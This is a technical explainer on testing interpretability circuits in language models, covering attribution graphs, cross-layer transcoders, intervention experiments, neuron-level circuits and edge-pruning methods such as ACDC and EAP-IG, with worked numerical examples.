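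After that the discrepancies compound. The direction gets worse gradually, but the errors in size can become what Ameisen and colleagues call catastrophic. By the formula, if the predicted response is twice as long as the real one, the error is 1.8 even with the cosine still at 0.8, which is worse than predicting no response. As a hypothetical example, suppose the predicted response grows 20% too much at every layer. After five layers it is about 2.5 times as long as the real one, and if the cosine has fallen to 0.6 by then, the error is 4.2. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalization causes much of the problem.

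Larger CLTs reconstruct the model's activations better than small ones do, but here they made larger errors in size and were slightly less accurate in direction. Choosing a CLT by its reconstruction error may therefore mean choosing one that predicts the effects of interventions less well. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines to CLTs. Their errors were lower one layer after the change, but in the largest ones the errors grew slightly faster over the following layers. These results give no strong reason to prefer either type for predicting the effects of interventions.

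### How case studies can succeed anyway

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this decay seems at odds with the many interventions that worked as their graphs predicted. The two results are compatible, because a case study is a much less demanding test of the graph.

In a case study, the base model computes everything after the patched layers. The experimenter uses the graph only to choose which features to change and to predict which way the others should move. The replacement model isn't running, so its errors can't build up. They can in the layer-by-layer comparison, where the replacement model computes its response at each layer from an earlier response that is already partly wrong.

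Case studies also mostly check the direction of an effect, which is far easier to predict than the whole response. For a rough estimate of the difference, we can assume that predicted and real changes follow a joint normal distribution whose correlation equals the cosine. At a cosine of 0.4, the predicted sign is then right for 63% of features chosen at random and 81% of features with a predicted change of two standard deviations. A researcher who tested only a few strong predictions would usually see them confirmed, even though the normalized error at that cosine can't be lower than 0.84, which is hardly better than predicting no change.

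The grouped features, large steering factors and favourable layer ranges described earlier also helped. The researchers also concentrated on prompts where attention patterns were not central to the computation. These choices are reasonable for testing whether a mechanism exists, but they make the case studies' success rate a poor guide to how well a typical edge on a typical prompt would hold up. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level. They write that their graphs are far from the ideal of predicting how perturbing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature.

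### Replications in small language models

The 2025 replications by five organisations found that the method works outside Anthropic's models, but mostly did not measure how often. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs were generally sensible, with some uninterpretable parts and missing pieces. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas activated "Texas" features and then features for saying "Austin". The graph also had direct paths from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route was only part of the explanation.

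One of the replications included an intervention on features in Llama-3.2-1B that track where clauses end. It used ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may be what the suspect changed or the start of a new clause, as in "Because the suspect changed the file was discarded". Intervening on the features changed how the model continued the text, which is good evidence that they affect the model's final reading, but this is only one case. Lindsey and colleagues made large-scale comparisons on 260 prompts, but they used replacement scores, which don't test a graph's edges against the base model.

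Lindsey and colleagues also found signs that transcoders can misdescribe a computation that they reproduce well. Other researchers have presented evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs for addition instead show lookup features for particular pairs of digits. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training a sparse network preserves the information in the activations but can break up their geometric structure. Ablating a lookup feature may then have the predicted effect on one sum, even though the graph misrepresents how the model adds in general.

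*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, is useful because it studies a behaviour that others had already traced in the base model. Goodfire gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain MLP neurons suppress years below the starting year and promote years above it, whatever the starting year is.

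Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, an average of 79 active per token, and built a graph for this prompt. It took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely answers. Then it varied the starting year over about 100 prompts and calculated how strongly each feature would promote each possible answer.

Many of the features make sense, but they split the task differently from the neurons. One promotes years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it can promote 62 when the starting year is 90. Another is active only for starting years from 06 to 14, promotes answers from about 10 to 30 and suppresses higher ones. A third promotes even answers after odd starting years, which does not help with this task.

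Goodfire calculated these effects from the CLT's own decoder weights, so they describe the replacement model and are not evidence of a failed intervention. Many narrow features could add up to the same function as a few broad neurons, in which case both accounts would predict the right outputs. Ablations in GPT-2 could help decide between the two accounts. If the narrow feature corresponds to something real, removing its contribution should harm the answers for starting years from 06 to 14 and not affect the others. Selecting the features from a single prompt about 1711 also made narrow features like this one more likely to turn up.

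### Correlations from other kinds of graph

The closest comparison with the 0.72 comes from an image generator. Mazur and colleagues ablated features in the original FLUX.1[schnell] and compared the effects with their graphs' predictions. The Spearman correlation, averaged over 30 targets, was between 0.66 and 0.69, depending on how much of each graph they computed. Because they used per-layer transcoders and a very different kind of model, the similar figure suggests that moderate agreement isn't limited to CLTs or to one company's language model, though it doesn't show how accurate graphs of language models are.

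Increasing the number of backward passes per graph from 500 to 1,500 raised the correlation from 0.658 to 0.691 and doubled the size of the pruned graph. The more complete graphs were slightly better predictors, but most of the disagreement remained.

Mazur and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on what the correlation leaves out. A feature active on the word "dog" had negative edges to cat features. If those edges have the right sign, reversing the feature on a dog prompt should make a cat more likely. Reversing it alone never produced a cat in 36 images, and suppressing the dog features alone produced one. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36% of images, which fits the negative edges. But the combined test used different steering factors, so they can't attribute the whole difference to reversing the feature. They also think the graph predicts that reversing the feature alone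 would fail, so that part of the test could hardly have counted against the graph.

In the other experiment, they tried to correct the model's habit of drawing objects in their usual red even when the prompt asks for another colour, such as a white stop sign. They suppressed the main red feature together with three others, chosen in various ways. When the three were chosen from the graph, 82.1% of 240 images had the requested colour. This fell to 76.7% with features that tend to be active at the same time as the red one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Suppressing the features from the graph destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for the co-active features. So a graph can predict interventions well and still add only a little to what co-activation would have predicted, which may also be true of the 0.72.

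A search for work from 2026 found only one paper that reports checking a graph's edge weights against interventions on a language model. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) studied Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. They averaged the model's activations over each turn of a conversation and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages, rather than finding features at every token. Their graphs have nodes for each turn and layer, so the graphs stay small even for long conversations. They report that they validated the edge weights through intervention experiments.

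The edges are first-order approximations, so an intervention could have contradicted them. But the features describe only what the tokens in a turn have in common. When Der and colleagues used them to reconstruct the activations at individual tokens, the normalized error was 1.8, so the result doesn't apply to graphs that explain a single next token.

### Graphs of a model whose facts have changed

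In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) provide evidence on node influence from a second language model, Gemma-2-2B, using a public CLT of 426,000 features. They edit the weights of several MLP layers to change one fact in the model, for example so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They build one graph before the edit and another after it, then pick out the features that changed.

They tested these features by patching them in the unedited model and comparing the effects with those of equally large sets chosen by influence, by activation or at random. Ranking features by influence alone suppressed the old answer about as well as their method did. Patching the top 5% of features lowered the answer's score by a median of 41.3 with the influence ranking and 42.4 with theirs, over 24 edits. When they kept only features that had changed more than they did on control prompts, the influence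 ranking lowered the score by 35.3 and theirs by 24.8. Their method was better at promoting the new answer, with an effect of 9.98 compared with 5.90 for the influence ranking when this filter was not applied.

Sets ranked by activation did substantially worse than the sets Friedman and Song's method selected, and for single features the activation ranking was no better than chance. Ameisen and colleagues found the same order. Friedman and Song took each set's result at its best steering factor, which could be as extreme as −8, and at its best range of layers. All the sets had this advantage, so comparing them is reasonable. The absolute sizes of the effects are not informative, since a fall of 41 logits is far larger than any ordinary gap between two plausible answers.

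They also measured how the edit changed the graph. In 20 trials, they used the CLT trained on the unedited model to build graphs for the edited one. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 and the completeness score by about 0.06. On prompts about other subjects with the same original answer, neither score changed much. Training the CLT further on general text from the edited model did not restore the replacement score.

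The replacement score fell because more of the edited model's computation runs through error nodes, presumably because the old features describe the new association poorly. The fall doesn't show that more edges are wrong. The affected prompts were exactly those where the model had begun to work differently, and the graphs for the other prompts still looked as good as before. An experimenter who checks an edge by changing feature A and reading feature B has a milder version of the same problem, because they apply the CLT's encoder to activations that the intervention has altered.

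## Why edges and interventions disagree, and how to find the cause

Suppose a graph predicts that removing feature A will lower feature B's preactivation by 0.3, but it falls by only 0.05 in the base model. The transcoder may have learned a different computation from the base model's, the graph may lack an important node, or the local replacement model may hold something fixed that changes in the base model. Each fault has a different remedy, and researchers can rarely identify the fault from a single failed prediction.

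The disagreement may also come from a flaw in the experiment, such as double counting or a badly chosen range of layers. Because the CLT's encoder may measure B incorrectly after an edit, experimenters should also check the logits and the raw MLP outputs.

### A transcoder that learned a different algorithm

Olah calls the memorized feature in his toy transcoder a datapoint feature. It adds the following to the output y:

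p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Here p is the repeated input, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, λ scales the response, and b sets how close x must be to p before the feature becomes active. In an idealised case, λ is 1, b is 2 and no other feature is active. The first three coordinates then behave as follows:

| Input | Activation of the datapoint feature | Transcoder's output | Base network's output |
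|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | 0.9 | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 1, 1) |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |

Removing one input eliminates all three outputs in the transcoder but only one in the base network. A graph built on (1, 1, 1) would connect every input to every output through the datapoint feature, although six of those nine connections don't exist in the base network. The transcoder that Olah trained is less extreme. It also has a feature for each of the three coordinates, rotated so that it is inactive on p, and some of these features would presumably become active at (0, 1, 1).

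To find such features automatically, Olah scores each feature f by what it writes on the repeated input, y_f(p):

m = ReLU(y_f(p)·p̂ − max_j y_f(p)·e_j)

where p̂ is p scaled to length 1 and e_j is the unit vector for coordinate j, one of the first three. A feature that writes (1, 1, 1) scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73. An ordinary feature that writes (1, 0, 0) scores 0. When he varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, the product of the two determined whether datapoint features formed.

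Web text repeats many passages, such as software licences, so transcoders for language models may well learn datapoint features for them. But language models also memorize passages, and in those cases a datapoint feature is correct. To find out whether the base model or only the transcoder memorized a passage, one can change the passage one word at a time and compare the real MLP output with the transcoder's prediction. If the prediction collapses while the real output changes only partly, the transcoder memorized something that the base model didn't.

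Goodfire's greater-than features may be another case of a different algorithm, though the evidence is mixed. In this task, the starting year does not affect the feature that promotes years above 60, but in the texts that activate it most, the feature responds to the later years in a series of dates. Goodfire suggests that the first measurement covers the feature in isolation, whereas in the full model it acts together with others.

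Olah's proposed remedy is Jacobian matching. A layer's Jacobian is the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. At (1, 1, 1), the two Jacobians in the idealised case are

J_MLP = [1 0 0; 0 1 0; 0 0 1]

J_transcoder = [1 1 1; 1 1 1; 1 1 1]

Although the outputs match exactly, the Jacobians differ in six entries. Jacobian matching adds a penalty for this difference to the training loss:

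‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖_F²

This is the sum of the squared differences between entries, which is 6 here. Computing every entry would be extremely expensive in a real model, so Olah uses an equivalent average over random directions v, with a constant K:

E_v K ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

For example, suppose v picks out one of the three coordinates at random. With v = (1, 0, 0), the base network gives (1, 0, 0) and the transcoder gives (1, 1, 1), so the squared difference is 2. The other two coordinates also give 2, so the average is 2, and with K = 3 the penalty is 6 as before.

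In the toy model, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the three coordinates stayed slightly rotated. There are at least two reasons to be cautious about using it on a language model. The first is that a transcoder can get around the sparsity penalty by adding features with large weights that are barely active. For example, ReLU(100x − 99.99) activates at only 0.01 when x = 1, so it may add little to the sparsity penalty, but its slope is 100. Olah says that a tanh penalty like the one described earlier helps. The second reason is superposition. If a base model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian includes about nine weak responses that are side effects of the sharing. Matching the Jacobian perfectly would force the transcoder to copy them.

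The penalty also compares slopes only at the training inputs, and an ablation is a large step away from them, so even a transcoder trained with the penalty needs testing by intervention.

### Chains that become parallel routes

In the base model, A may activate B, which then raises the answer's score. A CLT can represent the same effect without B, because A's decoder vectors can write to the later layers directly. The graph then has a direct edge from A to the answer, and B is weak or missing.

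As an example with invented figures, suppose that on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" the Copenhagen features (A) raise the score of "Denmark" by 3 in the base model, 0.5 directly and 2.5 by activating the Denmark features (B). Suppose also that the CLT graph attributes the whole 3 to A directly.

| Experiment | Change the graph predicts | Change in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | −3 | −3 |
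| Remove A and hold B at its normal activation | −3 | −0.5 |

Removing A alone gives a result that matches the graph, so the chain shows up only if B is also clamped (held at its normal activation). This test works if the experimenter edits A's output at the first layer it writes to and lets the later layers respond. Constrained patching over all the layers A writes to would also subtract B's share, so the score would fall by 3 even with B clamped.

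The CLT may have no usable feature for B. In that case, a per-layer transcoder can supply one, as it did for Denmark in the per-layer graph described earlier.

Merging features across layers is often harmless. Ameisen and colleagues note that in many models the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, so later layers' outputs overwhelm earlier information unless the model keeps amplifying it. A run of seven Copenhagen features may do little more than keep one concept readable. A single CLT feature summarizes that run fairly and avoids the risk that one missing feature will break the path. Losing the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features is more serious because it hides a second concept that an experimenter could have changed.

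### Attention patterns that the graph holds fixed

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to features for saying "Sally" and to the answer. These edges are correct but explain very little, because they leave out why attention heads copy "Sally". The heads copy it because it came after "Aunt" and the current word is also "Aunt", a pattern known as induction. Suppressing the "Sally" features with attention frozen will confirm the graph. An experiment can reveal the omission only if it lets the model recompute its attention and suppresses something that affects where the heads attend.

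A multiple-choice question causes the same problem. When asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the model answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature active on tokens that follow "(b)", but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these were crucial.

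Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing step. Before normalization across positions, a head's attention score is

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where x_q is the residual stream at the position doing the attending (the query), x_k is the stream at the position it may attend to (the key), and W_QK is a matrix belonging to the head. If both streams are sums of features, the score splits into a term for each pair of a query feature i and a key feature j:

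a_i a_j · v_iᵀ W_QK v_j

where a is a feature's activation and v its vector. There are also terms for biases and reconstruction errors. With a hundred features active at each position, this gives 10,000 pairs, which Kamath and colleagues sort by size.

They also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge. This is hard in a CLT graph because a feature's effect can pass through several heads in a row, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of layers. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so no edge passes through more than one head in sequence. But edges through MLP layers are then no longer linear, and may hold only very close to the original prompt.

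On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues took the heads that contributed most, between 3% and 10% of all heads, and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" from their attention scores alone, so what the heads would copy stayed the same. The model stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts instead. This is a much better test than suppressing the features everywhere, because the change can only come from where the heads attend. When the researchers froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that other heads compensate when they are not frozen.

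In the multiple-choice case, they found that the relevant heads always tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice. They suppressed the correct-answer features on option B and, in some runs, added them to option A or C. They think the results validate the mechanism.

How much a head attends to a position depends on the other positions' scores as well as the terms in that position's own score. Suppose removing a feature lowers one position's score from 4 to 2. If the only other position has a score of 3, the first position's share of the attention falls from 73% to 27%. If the other position has a score of 0, the first position's share falls only from 98% to 88%. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at all positions but have no automatic way to find the competing positions that matter.

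Other methods replace the attention layers with trained components. The features of multitoken transcoders, described on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, move information between positions using weighted mixtures of the base model's attention patterns. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes the Neuronpedia graphs mentioned earlier, which build on work by the research group OpenMOSS. Each attention node in these graphs lists the query and key features responsible for where it attends, individually and in pairs. These attention components are trained imitations too, so they can learn a different algorithm or leave errors. Kamath and colleagues analyse the real heads instead.

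Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) also work with the real heads in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They split the space in which queries and keys interact into a few readable components, and find that attention scores are high when query and key features align within them.

### Inputs that come from error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for an office macro that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled letters and random capitals. The model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so we cannot trace where the refusal features got their input. The CLT had probably seen little text like this in training. It also lacks features for some of the concepts that the base model represents on more ordinary prompts.

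Error nodes can also make predictions wrong for features that the graph does show. The local replacement model holds each error constant, but in the base model the unexplained part of an MLP's output depends on the input. Suppose B's preactivation is 0.9, with 0.3 from A, 0.2 from other features and 0.4 from error nodes. The graph predicts that removing A will leave 0.6. If the unexplained part also depends on A, its contribution might fall from 0.4 to 0.1, which would leave a preactivation of 0.3.

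One can check for this by removing A in the base model, letting the later layers run, and measuring the error again. The new error is each new MLP output minus the CLT's new prediction of it. If the error has changed in the direction that B reads, A also acts on B through something that the CLT doesn't represent.

For the scrambled request, one could replace the MLP outputs on the scrambled words with the CLT's reconstruction, which removes the reconstruction errors from the base model. If the model still refuses, the features in the graph are enough to cause the refusal. If it stops refusing, the errors may matter, or the edit may have done general damage. Removing random vectors of the same size would help to distinguish these explanations. If the errors do matter, the remedy is a larger CLT or one trained on more text like this request.

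Ameisen and colleagues count the gap between a feature's label and its real behaviour as another major source of error. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. If a researcher found a feature for saying "during" on one prompt and suppressed it on another, they might see no effect because the feature was already off. The edge may be correct on the first prompt even though the feature doesn't drive "during" on every prompt.

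### Features that are off

The graph has no nodes for inactive features, but the model's output can depend on what keeps them off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and questions with known answers suppress a group of "can't answer" features. An explanation of why the model made up an answer should therefore include what kept the "can't answer" features off.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +1.5 from the rest of the prompt and −2.0 from the known-person features. Its preactivation is −0.5, so it is off. Removing the known-person features raises the preactivation to +1.5 and switches the feature on. The graph might predict only a somewhat weaker answer, but the base model could instead output a statement that it doesn't know the person. A sudden change to an answer that no node in the graph promotes is a reason to look for inactive features.

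The experimenter can apply the encoder after the edit, list the features that became active, and run the edit again with those features held at zero to see whether they caused the unexpected change. This works only if the experimenter already knows what to remove. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by pairing prompts about known people with prompts about invented ones, such as Michael Jordan and "Michael Batkin", and looking at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. They also suggest searching for features that are one ablation away from becoming active.

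Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve the problem. To get connections that hold beyond one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the virtual weight from feature i to feature j by a measure of how often the two are active together:

V_ij · E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

This removes many accidental connections. But if i always switches j off, the two are never active together, so E[a_i a_j] is zero and the strongest inhibition disappears from the result.

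### Normalization and effects of the wrong size

The local replacement model keeps the normalization denominators at their original values, so its predictions fail when an edit makes the residual stream much larger or smaller.

Suppose the stream has two coordinates, (3, 4), and normalization divides them by the stream's length, 5. Feature B reads the first coordinate and feature D reads the second. Feature A supplies all of the second coordinate and none of the first, so the graph has no edge from A to B.

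| Steering factor for A | Stream | B, predicted | B, base model | D, predicted | D, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no edit) | (3, 4) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 | (3, 0) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (3, 20) | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 0.99 |

Removing A raises B by two thirds because the same 3 is now a larger part of the stream. With a factor of 5, the graph correctly predicts that D will rise, but by 3.2 instead of the actual 0.19. This could explain much of the error in size that built up over the layers when Ameisen and colleagues compared the two models.

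If normalization causes the disagreement, features unrelated to A should all grow or shrink by a similar proportion. To confirm this, the experimenter can run the edit twice in the base model, once with the original denominators and once with new ones. If the result matches the prediction only with the original denominators, normalization explains the difference. Multiplying the prediction by the original denominator and dividing by the new one corrects it for a single step. In the example, D's 4.0 becomes 0.99. The corrections compound over several layers, so keeping edits small is usually simpler.

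### Circuits in the base model's own neurons

Many of these faults come from the transcoder, so it may be better to do without one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits directly through the neurons inside the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work had mostly compared learned features with the MLP layers' outputs. Using the neurons instead made circuits about a hundred times smaller. On subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, with the other neurons fixed at their average activations.

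This approach has no reconstruction errors and no transcoder that could have learned a different algorithm or merged a chain. But the edges still come from a linearized copy of the model. Arora and colleagues freeze attention patterns and normalization denominators, much as in a CLT graph. They also have to freeze part of each neuron's nonlinearity. Llama uses SiLU(x) = x · σ(x), where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the linearized model keeps σ(x) at its original value.

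Suppose a neuron's input is 1, with +3 from A and −2 from other sources. This example leaves out the second factor by which Llama multiplies the result. The neuron's activation is 1 × 0.73 = 0.73. In the linearized model, A contributes 3 × 0.73 = 2.19, so removing A should lower the activation by 2.19. In the real model, removing A changes the input to −2 and the activation to −2 × 0.12 = −0.24, so the activation falls by only 0.97. The edge is more than twice as large as the real effect, even though every neuron belongs to the base model. A transcoder avoids this particular error because it learns to predict the MLP's output without going through the real neurons.

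Inactive units are a problem here too. Arora and colleagues score a neuron by multiplying its activation by a derivative, so a neuron whose activation other neurons have pushed close to zero also scores close to zero and drops out of the circuit.

They ran their final evaluations on the original model, which gives much stronger evidence than the edge scores alone. To test edges, they started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and kept the strongest connections. With about 100,000 edges, the circuit reproduced over 80% of the behaviour. However, their description suggests the test ablated only neurons that had lost all their incoming or all their outgoing edges. If so, the test shows that the edges help select the right neurons, but not that each remaining edge is real.

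They also found six groups of neurons for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, with roles such as "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". Steering each group except "state" changed the model's most likely answer. The "state" neurons had high attribution scores and sensible descriptions, so only the intervention gave a reason to doubt them. They may still have had a smaller effect, since an answer's probability can change without changing which answer is most likely.

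*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the next steps by grouping the neurons in such a circuit and using language models to describe what each group does. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing most of the 64 groups hardly changed the most likely answers. Removing the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, presumably as the start of "Oklahoma City".

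The clearest evidence that neuron circuits still need to be tested with interventions comes from a second experiment in *ADAG*. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes gives harmful medical advice in response to a confused request about leftover pills. Arora and colleagues calculated how each group's attribution correlated with the rate of harmful answers across 150 rewordings of the request. They then removed or doubled the groups on the original prompt and generated 50 answers under each condition. Without intervention, 28% of answers to that prompt were harmful. The table gives the results for five of the 20 groups.

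| Group, as labelled by the system | Correlation with harmful answers | Harmful answers when removed | Harmful answers when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

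Removing the first two groups had the effect their correlations suggest, but removing the other three had the opposite effect. Although the name "Medication safety deflection" and the group's correlation both suggest that it prevents harmful advice, removing it eliminated harmful advice altogether. Strengthening this group as a safety measure would have had no benefit and might have increased harmful advice.

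The correlations compare different prompts, while the interventions use only one, so both results can be correct. Arora and colleagues think that the "urgent medication reminders" group helps the model follow instructions in general, which would explain why removing it stopped the harmful answers. Another possible reason is that *ADAG* leaves out effects on queries and keys, so it would miss a group that acts by redirecting attention. Testing this would require repeating the interventions with attention frozen.

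Working with neurons therefore removes some causes of disagreement, but it doesn't remove the need for interventions in the base model.

### From symptom to next test

Several of these causes can act at once, so it is best to change one thing at a time. Rerunning an edit with attention or normalization frozen is quick and worth doing before training another transcoder.

| What the experimenter sees | Likely cause | Next test |
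|---|---|---|
| The prediction fails on small variations of a common passage, where the transcoder's output changes far more than the real one | A datapoint feature | Change one word at a time and compare the real and predicted MLP outputs |
| Removing A works as predicted, but holding B at its normal activation blocks most of the effect | The CLT merged a chain into a direct edge | Edit A at its first layer only, with and without B held, and look for the chain in a per-layer graph |
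| The effect appears only when the model recomputes attention | The feature changes where heads attend | Edit the feature only in the attention scores of the heads involved |
| B changes by the wrong amount, and much of its input comes from error nodes | The unexplained part also depends on A | Measure the errors again after the edit |
| The model switches to an answer that no node in the graph promotes | The edit released a feature that had been off | List the newly active features and repeat the edit with them held at zero |
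| The direction is right but the size is wrong, and unrelated features change by a similar proportion | Frozen normalization | Repeat the edit with the original denominators |
| The edge holds on the original prompt but not on similar ones | The feature is narrower than its label | Check whether it is active on the new prompts |
| B falls as predicted, but the answer stays the same | Other components compensate, or the answer doesn't depend on B | Repeat the edit with the other components held at their normal activations |
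| A neuron graph gets the direction right but overestimates the effect | The frozen part of the neuron's nonlinearity | Recompute the neuron's activation from its changed input |

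## Pruning the base model to test a whole circuit

The tests described so far changed one feature or group at a time and left the rest of the model running. They can show that certain parts matter, but not that those parts are enough. Twenty components might each pass an ablation test while the model still depends on hundreds of others. Model pruning tests the whole set at once. On the IOI task, with Mary, John and the drink, it goes like this:

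1. Run a corrupted prompt with different names and save every activation.
2. Run the clean prompt. The components in the circuit compute as usual, but every connection outside the circuit delivers the saved value from the corrupted run.
3. Compare the output with the intact model's, and repeat over many prompts.

If the model still gives the same answer when everything outside the circuit is pruned, the circuit carries enough information to produce that answer. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) distinguishes pruning nodes from pruning edges. Pruning a node changes what every later component receives from it, while pruning an edge changes what only one component receives. Testing a claim about pathways therefore requires pruning edges.

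Most of this work prunes attention heads, MLP layers or neurons, which are parts of the base model. Transcoder features are not, so an experimenter testing a circuit from an attribution graph has to decide whether to keep or replace the reconstruction error, as well as keeping the chosen features' contributions to the MLP outputs and replacing those of the other features. Keeping the error may let the behaviour survive through something the graph doesn't explain, while replacing it adds the reconstruction damage described earlier.

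### Circuit faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(S) be the average logit difference when only the components in S run normally. M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit without the components in K. Circuit faithfulness is then

faithfulness = 100 × F(C) / F(M)

Wang, Variengien and colleagues, who traced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by hand in 2022, added two further criteria. A circuit is complete if removing any part K of it has the same result in the circuit as in the full model, so that

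|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

is small for every K inside C. A circuit is minimal if every component v is needed in some situation, so that

|F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))|

is large for at least one K that doesn't contain v.

Suppose a model has four heads. Head A raises the right name's score by 2. Head S lowers the wrong name's score by 1. Head B is a backup that adds 2 to the right name's score only if A is off. Head R does nothing.

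| Heads left running | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| A, B, S, R (the full model) | 3 |
| A, S | 3 |
| B, S, R (the full model without A) | 3 |
| B, S | 3 |
| B, R (the full model without A and S) | 2 |
| S | 1 |

The circuit {A, S} has a faithfulness of 100%, but it fails the completeness check with K = {A}. Removing A lowers the circuit's logit difference to 1 and leaves the full model's at 3, a gap of 2, so the circuit is missing something. Adding B closes the gap. B also passes the minimality check because removing it from {A, B, S} after A is gone lowers the logit difference from 3 to 1, even though removing B alone changes nothing. R fails the minimality check because removing it never changes the logit difference.

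Checking every subset K is impractical for large circuits, since a circuit of 26 components has about 67 million subsets. A faster check is to ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. Ablating {A, S} here leaves B and R, which still give a logit difference of 2, so most of the behaviour remains.

### Removing edges one at a time

With thousands of possible edges, researchers need an automatic way to choose which to keep. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, starts from the full model and works backwards from the output. It removes each edge in turn and measures how much further the output moves from the intact model's. If H is the current circuit, edge e stays out when

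D(M ‖ H∖e) − D(M ‖ H) < τ

where D is usually the KL divergence and τ is a threshold set in advance. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

ACDC is slow mainly because it runs the model at least once per edge. GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of edges, and CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter programming model, has 3.87 million. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024), ACDC took more than five hours on 200 IOI examples in GPT-2 small.

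The search is also greedy, meaning that it never revisits its decision about an edge. In the four-head example, if it tests B first, removing B has no effect, so the search discards B and keeps A. If it tests A first, B compensates for the loss, so the search discards A and keeps B instead. Both results are perfectly faithful, but the second omits A, which the intact model uses, and includes B, which it doesn't use.

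### Estimating all the edges from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids the separate runs by estimating what each ablation would do. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimated change in the measure L is

(ã_u − a_u) · ∂L/∂x_v

where a_u is u's normal activation, ã_u is the replacement value and x_v is v's input. The derivative says how fast L changes with that input, and the bracket says how far the ablation moves it. One clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass give a score for every edge, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring ones.

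The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from a_u to ã_u. Suppose an edge carries a value x = 3 and the answer's score is min(x, 1), which stops rising once x reaches 1. Replacing the 3 with 0 lowers the score by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

EAP-IG uses integrated gradients, which average the slope at several points between the two values. At 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 the slopes are 1, 0 and 0, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying by the change of −3 gives −1, which is correct. This requires one backward pass per point instead of one in total.

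EAP-IG seems to be worth the extra compute. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave several methods the same number of edges and measured how often the resulting circuits gave the intact model's answer on new prompts. On IOI, circuits averaged 90.5% for EAP, 94.7% for ACDC and 98.1% for EAP-IG. On one task in a small model with a built-in circuit, EAP averaged 26% and EAP-IG reached 100%.

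### The replacement value has to match

The estimate also depends on ã_u. Consider two edges with the same slope of 1:

| Edge | Normal value | Average value | Estimate for zero ablation | Estimate for mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 9.5 | −10 | −0.5 |
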